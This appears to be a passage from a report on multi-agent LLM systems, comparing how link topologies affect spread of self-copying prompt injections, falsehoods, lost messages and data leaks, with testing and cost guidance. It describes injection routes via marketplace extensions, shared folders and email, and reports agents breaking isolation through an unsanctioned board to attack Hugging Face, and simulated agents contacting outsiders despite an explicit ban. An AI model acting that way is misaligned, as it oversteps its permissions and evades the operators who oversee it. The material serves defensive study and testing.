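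Clean-up is also easier when fewer agents are affected. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once an idea has taken hold in much of a network, the operator has to reset most of the affected agents at the same time, because any that aren't reset can affect the others again.

The 55 per cent figure is probably too high for an ordinary firm. In the paired meetings, each agent had a single partner and usually no work to do. An agent with five colleagues and a deadline would have less time to persuade each of them.

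### The model, the agent's work and a short warning

Some models hardly spread these instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread them even when the researchers put one in its standing instructions, and it deleted the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its susceptibility.

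A model that resists one kind of message may not resist another. In the coding team, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the message about AI supremacy, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected it. But in the paired meetings, both passed on instructions to perform an action. A firm that tests its agents only with openly harmful views could miss the messages most likely to spread.

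A resistant agent is more useful in a sparse team. In a chain, an agent that does not pass the instruction on protects every agent after it, whereas in a complete graph it protects only itself, because the instruction can reach the others by other routes. A firm that can afford a resistant model for only one agent should therefore consider placing it between the agents that read outside material and the rest of the team.

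Agents also spread the instruction more slowly when they had work to do. An affected agent with a coding task often kept working on its project files and failed to pass the instruction on. Agents with no task or no defined role were the most susceptible. Agents were also much more suspicious when the researchers described the contact as coming from a social network.

A short warning had the largest effect. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions explaining that some ideas spread from agent to agent and telling them to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on. None of the four action instructions spread among agents with this warning. In many meetings, the warned agent persuaded the affected one to remove the instruction, so the link between them helped remove the instruction instead of spreading it.

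The researchers then tried to defeat the warning with more than 150 new messages, which they tested on Claude Haiku 4.5 over 15 generations. None travelled beyond one hop, and the best got through the first hop about 5 per cent of the time. Even if that rate had continued, the message would have tended to spread only if each agent met more than 20 others, so a team of six would have been safe with all its links in place.

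The warning probably works so well because every successful message contained an open request to repeat it, which is easy to recognise. It might fail against an influence that spreads without such a request, or against a jailbreak that makes the model ignore its standing instructions. But for the known kinds of self-copying instruction, a warning is an easy substitute for cutting links, and any estimate of the benefit of sparse links should assume that the agents have already been warned.

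### Spread in agent software that people use

Zhang and colleagues tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. They ran the unmodified program on an isolated network, with five models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful action. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials, and the researchers could follow it for up to five hops. It weakened as it spread, mainly because the models reworded the text when passing it on.

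At 63 per cent, 1/*p* is about 1.6, slightly lower than in the paired meetings. But the attack could include repeated attempts and follow-up messages, so a single contact would probably succeed less often. Those trials did not compare topologies either; they varied the model, the route and the harmful action.

The routes affect the count of links, because a shared channel or file links all the agents that use it. The most successful route, which worked in 82 per cent of trials, used extensions that agents install from a public marketplace and did not need messages to carry the instruction. Two agents with no direct link can therefore pick up the same instruction if both install the same extension.

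OpenClaw includes a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do, and turning it on stopped the attack completely. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined had enabled the controls that would stop the attack from copying itself. An experiment with the default settings therefore reflects current practice fairly well, but doesn't show how well a careful firm could protect itself.

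Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-copying messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They removed a spam campaign from 1.4 million posts, which left about 700,000. In around 2,000 of these, some 400 accounts tried to get other agents to spread a message. None of the messages clearly spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting on matching schedules produced most of the traffic, and other agents stopped soon after those accounts did.

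Any post on Moltbook could reach any agent, so the network was about as dense as a network can be, but its links were not enough to sustain spread. When the researchers built a local copy of the site and selected messages to spread there, they found none that could infect a second agent through ordinary posts. The agents distrusted posts from strangers and were distracted by other posts, and those that accepted a message diluted it when reposting.

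An attacker who can reach every agent directly may not need a self-copying message. As Papadopoulos and colleagues note, such an attacker can simply send many posts. Self-copying becomes useful when the agent with the right permissions is several hops away. Sparse links therefore remove the easy attack but leave a harder one, in which the message has to persuade each agent along the route.

### OpenAI's finding in simulated office work

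OpenAI reported in September 2026 that some of its models had copied hidden instructions into their output. It found this behavior with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. OpenAI made the discovery in June, during the training of GPT-5.6, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in the published examples, experimental models based on GPT-5.4-mini copied the instruction in email and file tasks, and GPT-5.5 copied it in a task using the messaging service Slack. In the email example, an assistant answering a routine message included the hidden instruction in its reply, where the recipient's own agent could have read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools it used for training and evaluation.

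In terms of the four steps, the models read the instruction, accepted it and sent it on. As Cross points out, the examples did not include a second agent that accepted the copy, so they demonstrate only a single hop and cannot be used to estimate *p*. They also did not compare topologies. They do show that an agent can send an instruction outside the team while doing its ordinary work. If the news agent may answer email, it has a link to everyone who writes to it, even if the diagram of the financial team shows only one link.

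OpenAI responded by adding self-copying to the goals GPT-Red pursues when it attacks models in training, and it expects future models to resist such instructions better. If that training lowered the success rate per contact from 55 to 10 per cent, an agent could contact up to nine new agents before spread tended to grow, compared with one today. A firm with six agents could then keep every link between them. It would need to measure the rate again whenever it changed models, because the new model might be more likely to follow the instructions.

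## Testing what the system loses when links are removed

A link that could carry a hostile instruction may also be a spare route for a correct fact, a constraint or a correction. Suppose the filings agent sends a competitor's revenue to both the analysis agent and the editing agent. If the firm removes the link to the editing agent, the figure can reach the final report only through the analysis agent. Ordinary tests may show no loss, because the spare route matters only when the analysis agent garbles the figure or fails to pass it on.

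Most of the tests described so far gave an agent wrong information. Information can also be missing, because a message got lost, arrived incomplete or passed through an agent that left part of it out. A defence against one problem may do little about the other. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, tested the Challenger and the Inspector of Huang and colleagues together. On a software benchmark, the team completed 68.1 per cent of tasks when nothing went wrong, 47.4 per cent when the experimenters garbled the agents' outputs, and 4.5 per cent when they shut agents down at random. An inspector can question a message but can't do the work of an agent that has stopped. The paper's own system, which replaces stopped agents, still completed 71.1 per cent.

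### One extra link to the deciding agent

Zhou and colleagues measured the value of a spare route by deliberately dropping, delaying or damaging messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. They used three models and 100 tasks from online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work.

The sequential design has three links. A planner sends a request to a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat design adds a link from the worker directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical design, a supervisor assigns the work and receives the evidence over a single two-way link, so there is no other route.

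When a fault reached its target, the flat team still completed 53.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for the sequential team and 3.2 per cent for the hierarchical one. The flat team has only four of the six possible links between four agents, so the result is evidence that one well-placed link helps, not that denser communication helps in general. The table shows where the link helped.

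| Message affected | Fault | Flat team's advantage over the sequential team (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the worker | Lost | At most 0.5 |
| Result returned by a tool | Lost | At most 0.7 |
| Result returned by a tool | Corrupted | At most 0.3 |
| Worker's evidence | Lost | 66.5 |
| Worker's evidence | Corrupted | 42.3 |

Nearly all the advantage of the direct link arises when the fault occurs as the worker hands over its evidence, because the link carries a copy that the fault has not affected. If the request never reaches the worker, neither route has any evidence to carry.

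The overall averages probably overstate how much the link would help against randomly placed faults, because five of the six main fault conditions affected the evidence. The scoring also favoured the flat team, because in some tasks a run with a correct final answer still failed if the expected evidence had not arrived.

Changing the topology helped far more than changing the model. In the same 1,408 disturbed cases, switching to the flat design fixed 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of the failures, while switching between DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models fixed 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. No model can use evidence it never received, so a stronger one would probably not make up for lost messages, though it might be better at noticing incomplete ones.

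The extra link mostly prevented failures that someone would have noticed. Among matched runs with complete records, the failure rate fell from 94.6 per cent in the sequential team to 32.1 per cent in the flat one. But the share of runs that failed without any immediate sign barely changed, from 17.6 to 16.6 per cent. A firm that adds an extra link therefore still needs to check that each message is complete.

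A team can sometimes recover without a spare route. In the website administration tasks, the worker often queried the site several times. Zhou and colleagues followed 110 runs with DeepSeek in which the sequential and hierarchical teams lost a tool result. The team later received another table from the site in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. In a separate experiment, software that resent lost messages and ignored duplicates raised success from 0 to 100 per cent for those two faults. A firm that wants to keep a chain for security could try resending lost messages before it restores any links.

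These remedies all depend on at least one route staying uncorrupted. When the experimenters corrupted both the evidence and every attempt to send it again, the sequential team failed in all 18 runs and the flat team succeeded in all 18. When they corrupted the direct link as well, the flat team also failed every time.

### Random failures and majority votes

Extra links could also help when agents themselves fail, provided that they fail independently. *ResMAS*, published in January 2026, gives each agent a fixed chance of producing a random answer in every round of a discussion. After three rounds, the team decides by majority vote. The study varies the chance of failure, *p*, from 0 to 1 and measures

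resilience = average accuracy over all values of *p* ÷ accuracy at *p* = 0.

A score of 0.8 means the team keeps, on average, 80 per cent of its undisturbed accuracy. Across 30 random graphs on a chess task, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links.

The effect of links was much weaker once the researchers optimised each team. The table gives the resilience of those teams on hard maths problems. The links run one way, so ten agents can have up to 90 links.

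| Agents | Fewest links | Middle | Most links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.813 (10 links) | 0.807 (20) | 0.806 (30) |
| 15 | 0.847 (15 links) | 0.847 (30) | 0.837 (45) |
| 20 | 0.849 (20 links) | 0.856 (40) | 0.853 (60) |

Tripling the links among ten agents made no visible difference to resilience. Doubling the number of agents from ten to twenty, with 20 links in both cases, raised it from 0.807 to 0.849. On the chess task and a set of multiple-choice questions, ten agents gained slightly from more links. All of these teams had at most a third of the possible links, so the results don't show what a complete graph would add.

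The agents' instructions mattered more than the links between them. With ten agents on the maths problems, a method that optimised only the links scored between 0.49 and 0.57, while random graphs whose agents had better instructions scored between 0.72 and 0.79. *ResMAS* produced instructions for agents to watch for misleading answers from others, which probably let them ignore a random answer however many links it came through.

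Random answers are also the easiest kind of error to outvote. On a question with ten options, two random answers agree a tenth of the time, so wrong answers rarely form a majority. By contrast, copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, and an attacker can choose a plausible wrong answer. An agent that gives a random answer in one round may also recover in the next, whereas a compromised agent can keep arguing for the wrong answer.

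### Agents that merge several inputs

Information can go missing even when every message arrives. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents preparing to deploy software. A configuration agent specifies a verified software image, a security agent names a different one, and a deployment agent merges their inputs into a complete, valid file that leaves out the verified image. A check of the finished file would find nothing wrong.

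They measured how often this happens by giving one agent a unique identifier and recording how far it travelled. In separate tasks, they planted a false statement and counted the later responses that treated it as true. The table averages the scores of four models: GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Qwen3.5-35B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the merging graph, separate branches lead to one final agent.

| Topology | One-way links among six agents | Distance the identifier travelled (% of the maximum) | Later responses that relied on the false statement (%) |
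|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 76 | 29 |
| Branching tree | 5 | 73 | 23 |
| Merging graph | 5 | 54 | 16 |
| Other graphs | Varies | 95 | 26 |
| Complete graph | 30 | 100 | 32 |

Topology explained 7 to 40 per cent of the variation in how far the identifier travelled, depending on the model. The chain, the tree and the merging graph have the same number of links, so link count cannot fully explain the difference. At each hop, agents in the merging graph dropped the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often as agents in the chain.

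An agent that merges inputs has to choose between them, and it tends to drop a constraint that only one branch carries. An agent in a chain has only one input, so it doesn't have to choose, although it can still forget things. Mazumder and colleagues suggest requiring agents that merge inputs to repeat each constraint explicitly, but they have not tested this. The advice would apply to the financial team if the firm switched to a star, because the editing agent would then merge five inputs.

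The merging graph also spread the fewest falsehoods, perhaps because merging drops false statements from a single branch as easily as true ones. A firm that tested this graph only with planted falsehoods would have rated it the safest of the five.

The complete graph had an advantage in reaching its perfect score, because every agent is one hop from the source and the identifier doesn't have to be forwarded. The researchers also wrote different tasks for each topology, and although they balanced subject and difficulty, some of the gaps in scores may come from the tasks. The evidence on false statements is weaker still, since the differences between topologies were statistically significant only for Llama.

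A link can therefore deliver a fact that has no influence on the recipient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, build a mathematical model around this distinction. If all agents follow the same prominent source, the group's final opinion rests on about two agents, however many links there are. If agents give equal weight to every neighbour over many rounds, and their errors are independent, the number of opinions that effectively count is

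(sum of all degrees)² ÷ sum of the squared degrees.

For six agents, this gives 6 for both the ring and the complete graph, 5.6 for the chain and 3.3 for the star. In this idealised case, cutting nine of the 15 links to form a ring loses nothing in the long run, but cutting ten to form a star loses almost half the team's opinions. Real teams rarely have many rounds, however, and a ring takes longer than a complete graph to pool what its agents know.

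### Whether the type of failure explains the disagreement

These results seem to conflict with the studies that favour sparse graphs. One possible explanation is that extra links help when failures are independent or information goes missing, but do harm when a wrong message is persuasive and other agents repeat it.

Much of the evidence fits. The flat team withstood lost messages, and random failures generally did less harm in teams with more links. By contrast, Jamshidi's ring limited the spread of planted falsehoods better than the complete graph did, and self-copying instructions spread less when they had to go through an intermediary. Some support also comes from a very different task. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, had GPT-4 agents harvest apples from shared trees while a disruptive bot overharvested and apples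 disappeared at random. Groups that could communicate preserved the trees better. But the study compared communication only with silence, so it doesn't show how many links are best.

In some results, more links also seemed to help when information was misleading rather than missing. The flat team had a 42.3-point advantage when the worker's evidence was corrupted. In *NetSafe*, extra links among honest agents appeared to help against an attacker that argued for ten rounds. Chataigner and colleagues found that biased answers changed fewer decisions in a complete graph than in a chain.

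Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) report the clearest exception in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. They tested a group of four strong agents, two weak ones and one misleading agent on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The misleading agent gave poor answers and claimed complete confidence. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after six rounds of discussion.

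| How agents judged messages | Graph | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the sender's stated confidence | Complete | 61.9 | 0.0 |
| By the sender's stated confidence | Sparser | 60.5 | 21.0 |
| By the recipient's own assessment | Complete | 61.4 | 58.6 |
| By the recipient's own assessment | Sparser | 62.4 | 61.4 |

The complete graph did much worse than the sparser one when agents trusted the sender, but nearly as well when they judged each answer themselves. Sparsity did not reliably replace that judgement. In a test on another competition with GPT-5.6 and three misleading agents, the scores of teams that trusted the sender fell from 57.1 to 5.7 per cent in both graphs.

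Agents that judge messages may need more links. In this method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers and can discard up to *F* of the worst, where *F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbours it might have. An agent therefore needs more than *F* neighbours to have any answers left after discarding *F*. To keep the whole team connected, the method also requires that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its group.

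A ring of six agents fails this condition even for *F* = 1, because if the ring is cut into two halves of three, no agent has more than one neighbour in the other half. A complete graph of six satisfies the condition for *F* = 2. The ring has the lower reproduction number, but only the complete graph offers a guarantee against a misleading neighbour. Niu and colleagues also derived a minimum number of links, but based it on the need to pool independent opinions. Their argument assumes that agents make independent errors, while the guarantee assumes that agents can recognise a bad answer. Each assumption often fails in teams.

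Where a fault enters seems to matter more than whether the information is missing or misleading. The table gives the likely effect of adding a link.

| | Fault starts in the agent that supplies the fact | Fault affects one link |
|---|---|---|
| Information is false | The link can spread the false version further | The link can bring a true copy that exposes the false one |
| Information is missing | The link is empty too, unless it leads to another source | The link can bring the missing copy |

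This explains why the flat team succeeded with corrupted evidence, since the corruption affected one message and left the worker's own evidence intact. It also explains the harm in Jamshidi's complete graph, where the false claims started inside agents. The *NetSafe* results fit if the honest agents could supply their own evidence. The table does not predict whether the recipient will believe the right version, which the AIME results suggest can decide the outcome.

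### A two-way test

A designer can test how removing links affects a particular team by injecting a false message, deleting a true one, and comparing the same topologies on both. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* offers a useful model because it forced both wrong and right answers in the same graphs. But forcing a right answer measures whether one agent can correct the team, so the designer would still have to delete a message to measure whether the team can manage without it.

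The questions should depend on a fact that only one agent holds, such as a competitor's revenue in the financial team. If every agent can work out the answer alone, deleting a message will appear harmless in any topology. A designer without suitable cases could start with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions in which each agent holds part of the evidence. *Consilience* (2026) reports that in tests of 15 models on HiddenBench, groups often reached the wrong answer even though their members together held all the necessary facts.

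For each question, the testers run every topology in five conditions:

| Condition | What the testers do in the financial team |
|---|---|
| No fault | Leave the revenue figure alone |
| False at the source | Make the filings agent report a wrong figure, with a plausible explanation |
| False on one link | Change the figure only in the message to the analysis agent |
| Missing at the source | Remove the figure from the filings agent's material |
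| Missing on one link | Delete only the message to the analysis agent |

As in the test with forced errors, testers should keep everything else the same across topologies and report each position separately. They should also repeat the link conditions for the other links that carry the figure, including any that only some topologies have.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an existing tool that can delay, drop or shorten messages between chosen agents and log each change in the record of the run. Shortened messages are worth testing in separate runs, since Zhou and colleagues found that they caused most of the unnoticed failures. To change a figure in a message, testers would need to edit the message or the agent's instructions.

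A failure after a link is deleted does not prove that the team needed that link. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate facts that never arrived from facts that arrived but were not used correctly. In one experiment, an agent received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions about it correctly. When allowed more reasoning, it answered all 25. Testers should therefore also give the deciding agent every fact directly. If it still gets the answer wrong, restoring links won't help.

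The result of a deletion test also depends on what agents send. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one was delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent alone can only estimate a 50 per cent chance of a match. Exchanging those estimates tells them nothing new, but they would know whether the connectors match if they exchanged the types instead. A link between the ledger and analysis agents could look useless in a deletion test only because it carries conclusions instead of figures.

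Replacing a two-way link with a one-way link can also lose information. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table and another a question about it, and limited their messages to 64 tokens. When the agent with the table had to send its entries without knowing the question, the team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the other agent could ask first, the team answered all 100 correctly. Writing the table more compactly removed the difference, so it might be possible to keep the one-way link and change the message format instead.

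The two halves of the test will often favour different networks, so the choice depends on how common each fault is. Suppose a false figure spoils 30 per cent of reports in the complete graph and 18 per cent in the ring, while a lost message spoils 5 per cent in the complete graph and 20 per cent in the ring. Switching to the ring then means 12 fewer spoiled reports for every 100 false figures, but 15 more for every 100 lost messages. If all spoiled reports do equal damage, the ring is better only when false figures are more than 1.25 times as common as lost messages.

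The firm can also try a third graph. If most of the ring's extra losses occur when the figure doesn't reach the editing agent, the testers can add a direct link from the filings agent to the editing agent and rerun all five conditions.

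## Checking that agents have no connections beyond the permitted ones

A test of a sparse topology is informative only if the agents can't reach each other outside the permitted connections, and a diagram of permitted messages often omits other routes. The writing agent may open a file that the news agent saved, search a database that the ledger agent updated, or read an email that the filings agent sent to a shared inbox. Jing and colleagues list five boundaries where an agent system can lose its isolation: between an agent and its user, its tools, its actions, other agents, and the outside environment. A message diagram covers only the boundary between agents.

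### What one shared folder does to a chain

Suppose the six financial agents form a chain from the ledger agent to the editing agent. If the firm then gives them a folder where all six can save and open files, the folder connects all 15 pairs of agents.

A connection through a folder is usually weaker than a direct message, because an agent has to open the file before the contents can affect it. But there are enough of these connections to matter. At 0.3 adoptions per link, the chain has a reproduction number of 0.54. If the folder adds half as many adoptions (0.15) between each pair of agents, the number rises to 1.26. A third as many (0.1) would raise it to just above one.

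The number of connections a shared folder creates depends on access rights. If two agents can save files and two others can only read them, the folder creates four one-way links. If all five other agents can read what each of the two saves, it creates ten.

Many systems let agents communicate through several channels. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, an experiment whose 27 agents have a group chat, email and shared documents. A diagram of the chat alone would omit connections through email and documents.

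Agents can also affect each other by working on the same thing, even when a diagram of their messages would show no links between them. *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* describes a test in which Anthropic put three copies of one model on a shared software project. Each copy ran on its own virtual machine and had to translate the same program into a different programming language. Nobody told the agents about each other, yet with every model family tested, they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

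Access rights can also overstate contact, since agents don't open every file they can. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) counted who read whose documents in simulations with 30 assistants. The assistants wrote between 441 and 658 documents per run, and between 77 and 148 of the 870 possible one-way pairs of writer and reader had contact through at least one document, a density of 9 to 17 per cent. A firm therefore needs to know both which files its agents can read and which they do read.

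### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them fully isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, through a service they all shared. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

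The intended topology had no links between agents, but the actual one had as many as 719,400 if all 1,200 agents could read each other's posts. One agent also became a hub without being appointed. It sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title (2026) that, according to OpenAI, agents had already been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking the platform.

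A small spot check could easily have missed the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 6 per cent of them took part, and a random sample of ten would have included no participants about 54 per cent of the time. Even METR's much larger investigation missed some of the communication.

An ordinary firm's agents may be less likely to do this. OpenAI describes the model that mainly drove the incident as a research prototype that it did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at roughly 5 per cent. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. A firm that tests its agents' isolation only with tasks they can finish might therefore see no unauthorised contact, so it makes sense to include impossible tasks too.

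### Stored content that has an effect days later

Files and memories can also carry content forward in time. Emergence AI, a New York start-up that develops agents, studied this in eight simulated towns with ten agents each and released the results in September 2026 as Emergence World 2 (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*). Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on a mixture. The town based on Grok 4.3 died out on the fourth day, which left seven for the researchers to attack.

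The first attack began on day four, with messages that led to a malicious page or contained harmful instructions. Agents in all seven towns recognised the danger and warned the others. But according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the agents didn't remove the harmful content in any of the towns. In the town based on Mistral Medium 3.5, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

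About 46 hours after the attack ended, an agent in the town based on Gemini 3.5 Flash found the attacker's link in an old message and tried to open it again. The attempt failed only because the page was already offline. According to Techno-Science, someone checking immediately after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

A planted falsehood also persisted. On day ten, the researchers sent every town a false notice that lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a refutation within 2 hours and 45 minutes. Over the next five days, Qubit reports, agents in that town still treated the shutdown as real in more than 500 queries, 56 of them from the agent that had published the refutation.

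On day 13, the researchers introduced a search tool that let any agent read the others' private diaries and notes. In a town of ten agents, this created up to 90 one-way links at once. How much the agents used these links varied by model. In the Gemini town, nine agents ran 185 searches, 140 of them by a single agent. In the GPT-5.5 town, no agent used the tool to read another's notes.

The town based on Claude Opus 4.8 showed that telling agents not to make contact may not stop them. Inc. Russia reports that the town's agents decided, unprompted, that they needed to reach people outside the simulation, and four real people replied. The agents kept this aim through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions, and gave up only when the researchers removed their means of making contact.

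Emergence ran each town only once, so the study shows that these things can happen but not how often. Its main conclusion is that protection should come from the software around the agents rather than from their judgement. As Qubit notes, Emergence sells services based on that idea.

### How far private data travels along permitted links

Knowing how far information travels without hidden connections helps us judge how much one would matter. *Topology Matters* (December 2025) measured this with a test called MAMA. One agent received a document containing invented personal details, such as an adoption certificate with a name, a date of birth and a reference number. Another agent tried to obtain the details by presenting its questions as necessary for the team's task. For up to ten rounds, the software showed each agent only its neighbours' responses, so the details could travel only along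 permitted links.

With six agents based on Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25.3 per cent of the details in a complete graph and 13.0 per cent in a chain. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 18.7 and 11.5 per cent. GPT-4o leaked 4.5 and 2.2 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini leaked about 4 per cent in both graphs. The choice of model therefore made more difference than the topology.

The Llama results also help separate the effect of the number of links from that of the distance between agents. The table averages these results by the number of hops between the agent with the document and the attacker.

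| Hops | Chain (% of details leaked) | Ring (%) | Complete graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 25.3 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 15.4 | – |
| 3 | 4.9 | 6.1 | – |
| 4 | 2.9 | – | – |
| 5 | 1.3 | – | – |

Neighbours in the chain leaked as much to each other as neighbours in the complete graph. The chain leaked less overall only because most of its agents were further apart, so a hidden channel that brings agents closer can do a lot of damage to a sparse topology. If a shared folder worked as well as a direct link, it would cut the distance between the ledger agent and the editing agent from five hops to one, and the share of details leaked between them could rise from 1.3 to about 25 per cent. The same folder would connect no new pairs in a complete graph, where all agents are already directly linked.

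Dates, times and places leaked most easily, names rarely leaked, and official identifiers such as credit card numbers almost never did. Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds. A short test may therefore be enough to find direct leaks, though it would miss information that an agent saves and uses later.

### Finding the real topology

The check begins with a list of every place where one agent can write and another can read. The list should follow the agents' actual access rights, because agents may use a service in ways its designers did not expect. For the financial team, it might look like this:

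| Place | Agents that can write | Agents that can read | One-way links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared folder | Filings, news, writing, editing | The same four | 12 |
| Team inbox | Filings, news, editing | Writing, editing | 5 |
| Search tool's saved results | Filings, news | Filings, news | 2 |
| Company website | Editing | News, through web searches | 1 |

The links in the last three rows all duplicate links in the first, so there are 12 distinct links, not 20. If the firm closed the folder, the eight links through the other places would remain.

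Next, the testers plant harmless marked data and check where it appears. They give each agent a different invented item for each place it can write to, so that the item identifies its source and route. The items must be unique because copies of one model often produce the same answer without any contact. The models in MAMA repeated dates far more readily than identity numbers, so using several kinds of item is safer. The testers should include at least one random code, which software can find by exact matching, and one distinctive fact, which an agent might reword. MAMA searched for exact matches and then used a second model to check whether the attacker's answer revealed any of the remaining details.

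Testers should search the text that each agent receives as well as what it writes, since an agent can read something without mentioning it. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a study of poisoned memory, measures the share of other agents whose prompts contained at least one planted item, and the same measure would suit this test. Searching only the outputs would require many more items. If an item had a 1.3 per cent chance of appearing in the output, as at the far end of the chain in MAMA, a test with 100 items would find nothing 28 per cent of the time. With 250 items, that would fall to about 4 per cent.

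When an item turns up where it shouldn't, the testers can close the suspected channel and run the test again. If the item still arrives, it has another route. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) uses this method to separate the influence of a shared, searchable web from that of the agents' private memories.

Some channels will be missing from the list because nobody thought of them. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave, including through outside documents and stored memory. A firm could ask a few people to spend a day trying to get an item from one agent to another by any route they can find, and a single success would prove that a connection exists.

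The testers then repeat the search after a delay. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), a study of agents that read online material in the background, shows how to separate immediate effects from stored ones. Some of its tests gave the agent a task in the same session, while others reset the session first, so any remaining effect had to come from memory. *MAPLE-Guard* also measures the share of planted items still active after a dormant period. The 46 hours in Emergence's study come from a single case, so testers can't use them to decide how long to wait. The financial team works quarterly, and an item that an agent saves in one quarter could turn up in the next quarter's report, especially if the agent saves it in its standing instructions, as agents often did with self-copying instructions.

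The firm should also repeat the check after each change to the system, such as a new tool, model or access right. The diary search in Emergence's towns shows how much one new tool can change.

Finally, the testers redraw the topology from what they observed. Suppose the financial team's diagram shows a chain from the ledger agent through the filings, news, analysis and writing agents to the editing agent. The testers find that items pass in both directions between every pair of the four agents that share the folder. Two of those six pairs were already linked, so the team has nine links instead of five. The longest route falls from five hops to three, and the route from the ledger agent to the editing agent falls from five to two. If the new links work as well as the old ones, the largest eigenvalue rises from 1.80 to 3.38 and the reproduction number from 0.54 to 1.02.

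A permitted route that no item used should stay on the drawing as a possible link, since an agent under different pressure might use it. If the firm wants to restore the chain, it should change the access rights instead of telling the agents to stay out of the folder. It could give each pair of neighbours a folder, an inbox and saved searches that no other agent can open. It would then need to repeat the check with new planted items, because agents may already have copied material from the old folder into their notes.

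## Calculating whether the protection is worth its cost to a firm

Once a firm knows that its limits on communication hold, it can compare what they prevent with what they cost. Counting everything per month, the limits pay if

incidents contained × loss avoided per incident + model costs saved > value of work done worse + value of work lost with missing messages.

An incident here is a mistake, planted falsehood or hostile instruction that spreads between agents and does damage. It counts as contained only if the damage would have happened without the limits. Stopping a wrong figure that the editing agent would have caught anyway has no value in this calculation.

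### An illustrative example

Suppose a firm's agents handle 10,000 jobs a month, worth $20 each. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Removing links between agents lowers the success rate by one percentage point, so 100 more jobs fail and the firm loses $2,000. The agents also send fewer messages, which saves $500 in model use. Removing the links therefore costs the firm a net $1,500 a month. If containing an incident saves $50,000, the firm breaks even when the missing links contain 1,500 ÷ 50,000 = 0.03 incidents a month, or about one every 33 months.

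This calculation leaves out lost messages. Suppose faults disrupt messages in 1 per cent of jobs, and the firm has removed the spare routes. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a team with a spare route completed about 50 percentage points more of the disrupted tasks than a chain did. At that rate, 50 more jobs would fail each month, at a cost of $1,000, and the limits would have to contain one incident every 20 months to be worth their cost. If staff also spent time looking for hidden connections, the limits would have to contain incidents more often.

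A firm could also use other measures, such as a short warning against self-copying instructions, a more resistant model or an inspector that reads messages. If a cheaper measure already stops 90 per cent of incidents, the limits can act only on the remaining tenth. The limits would then break even if the firm would have 0.3 incidents a month without either measure, or about one every three months. That is ten times the rate needed when the limits are used alone.

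Even this assumes that the limits on communication contain everything the cheaper measure misses. A jailbreak split into harmless-looking steps could get past both those limits and a warning about self-copying.

### What fewer links save and lose in ordinary work

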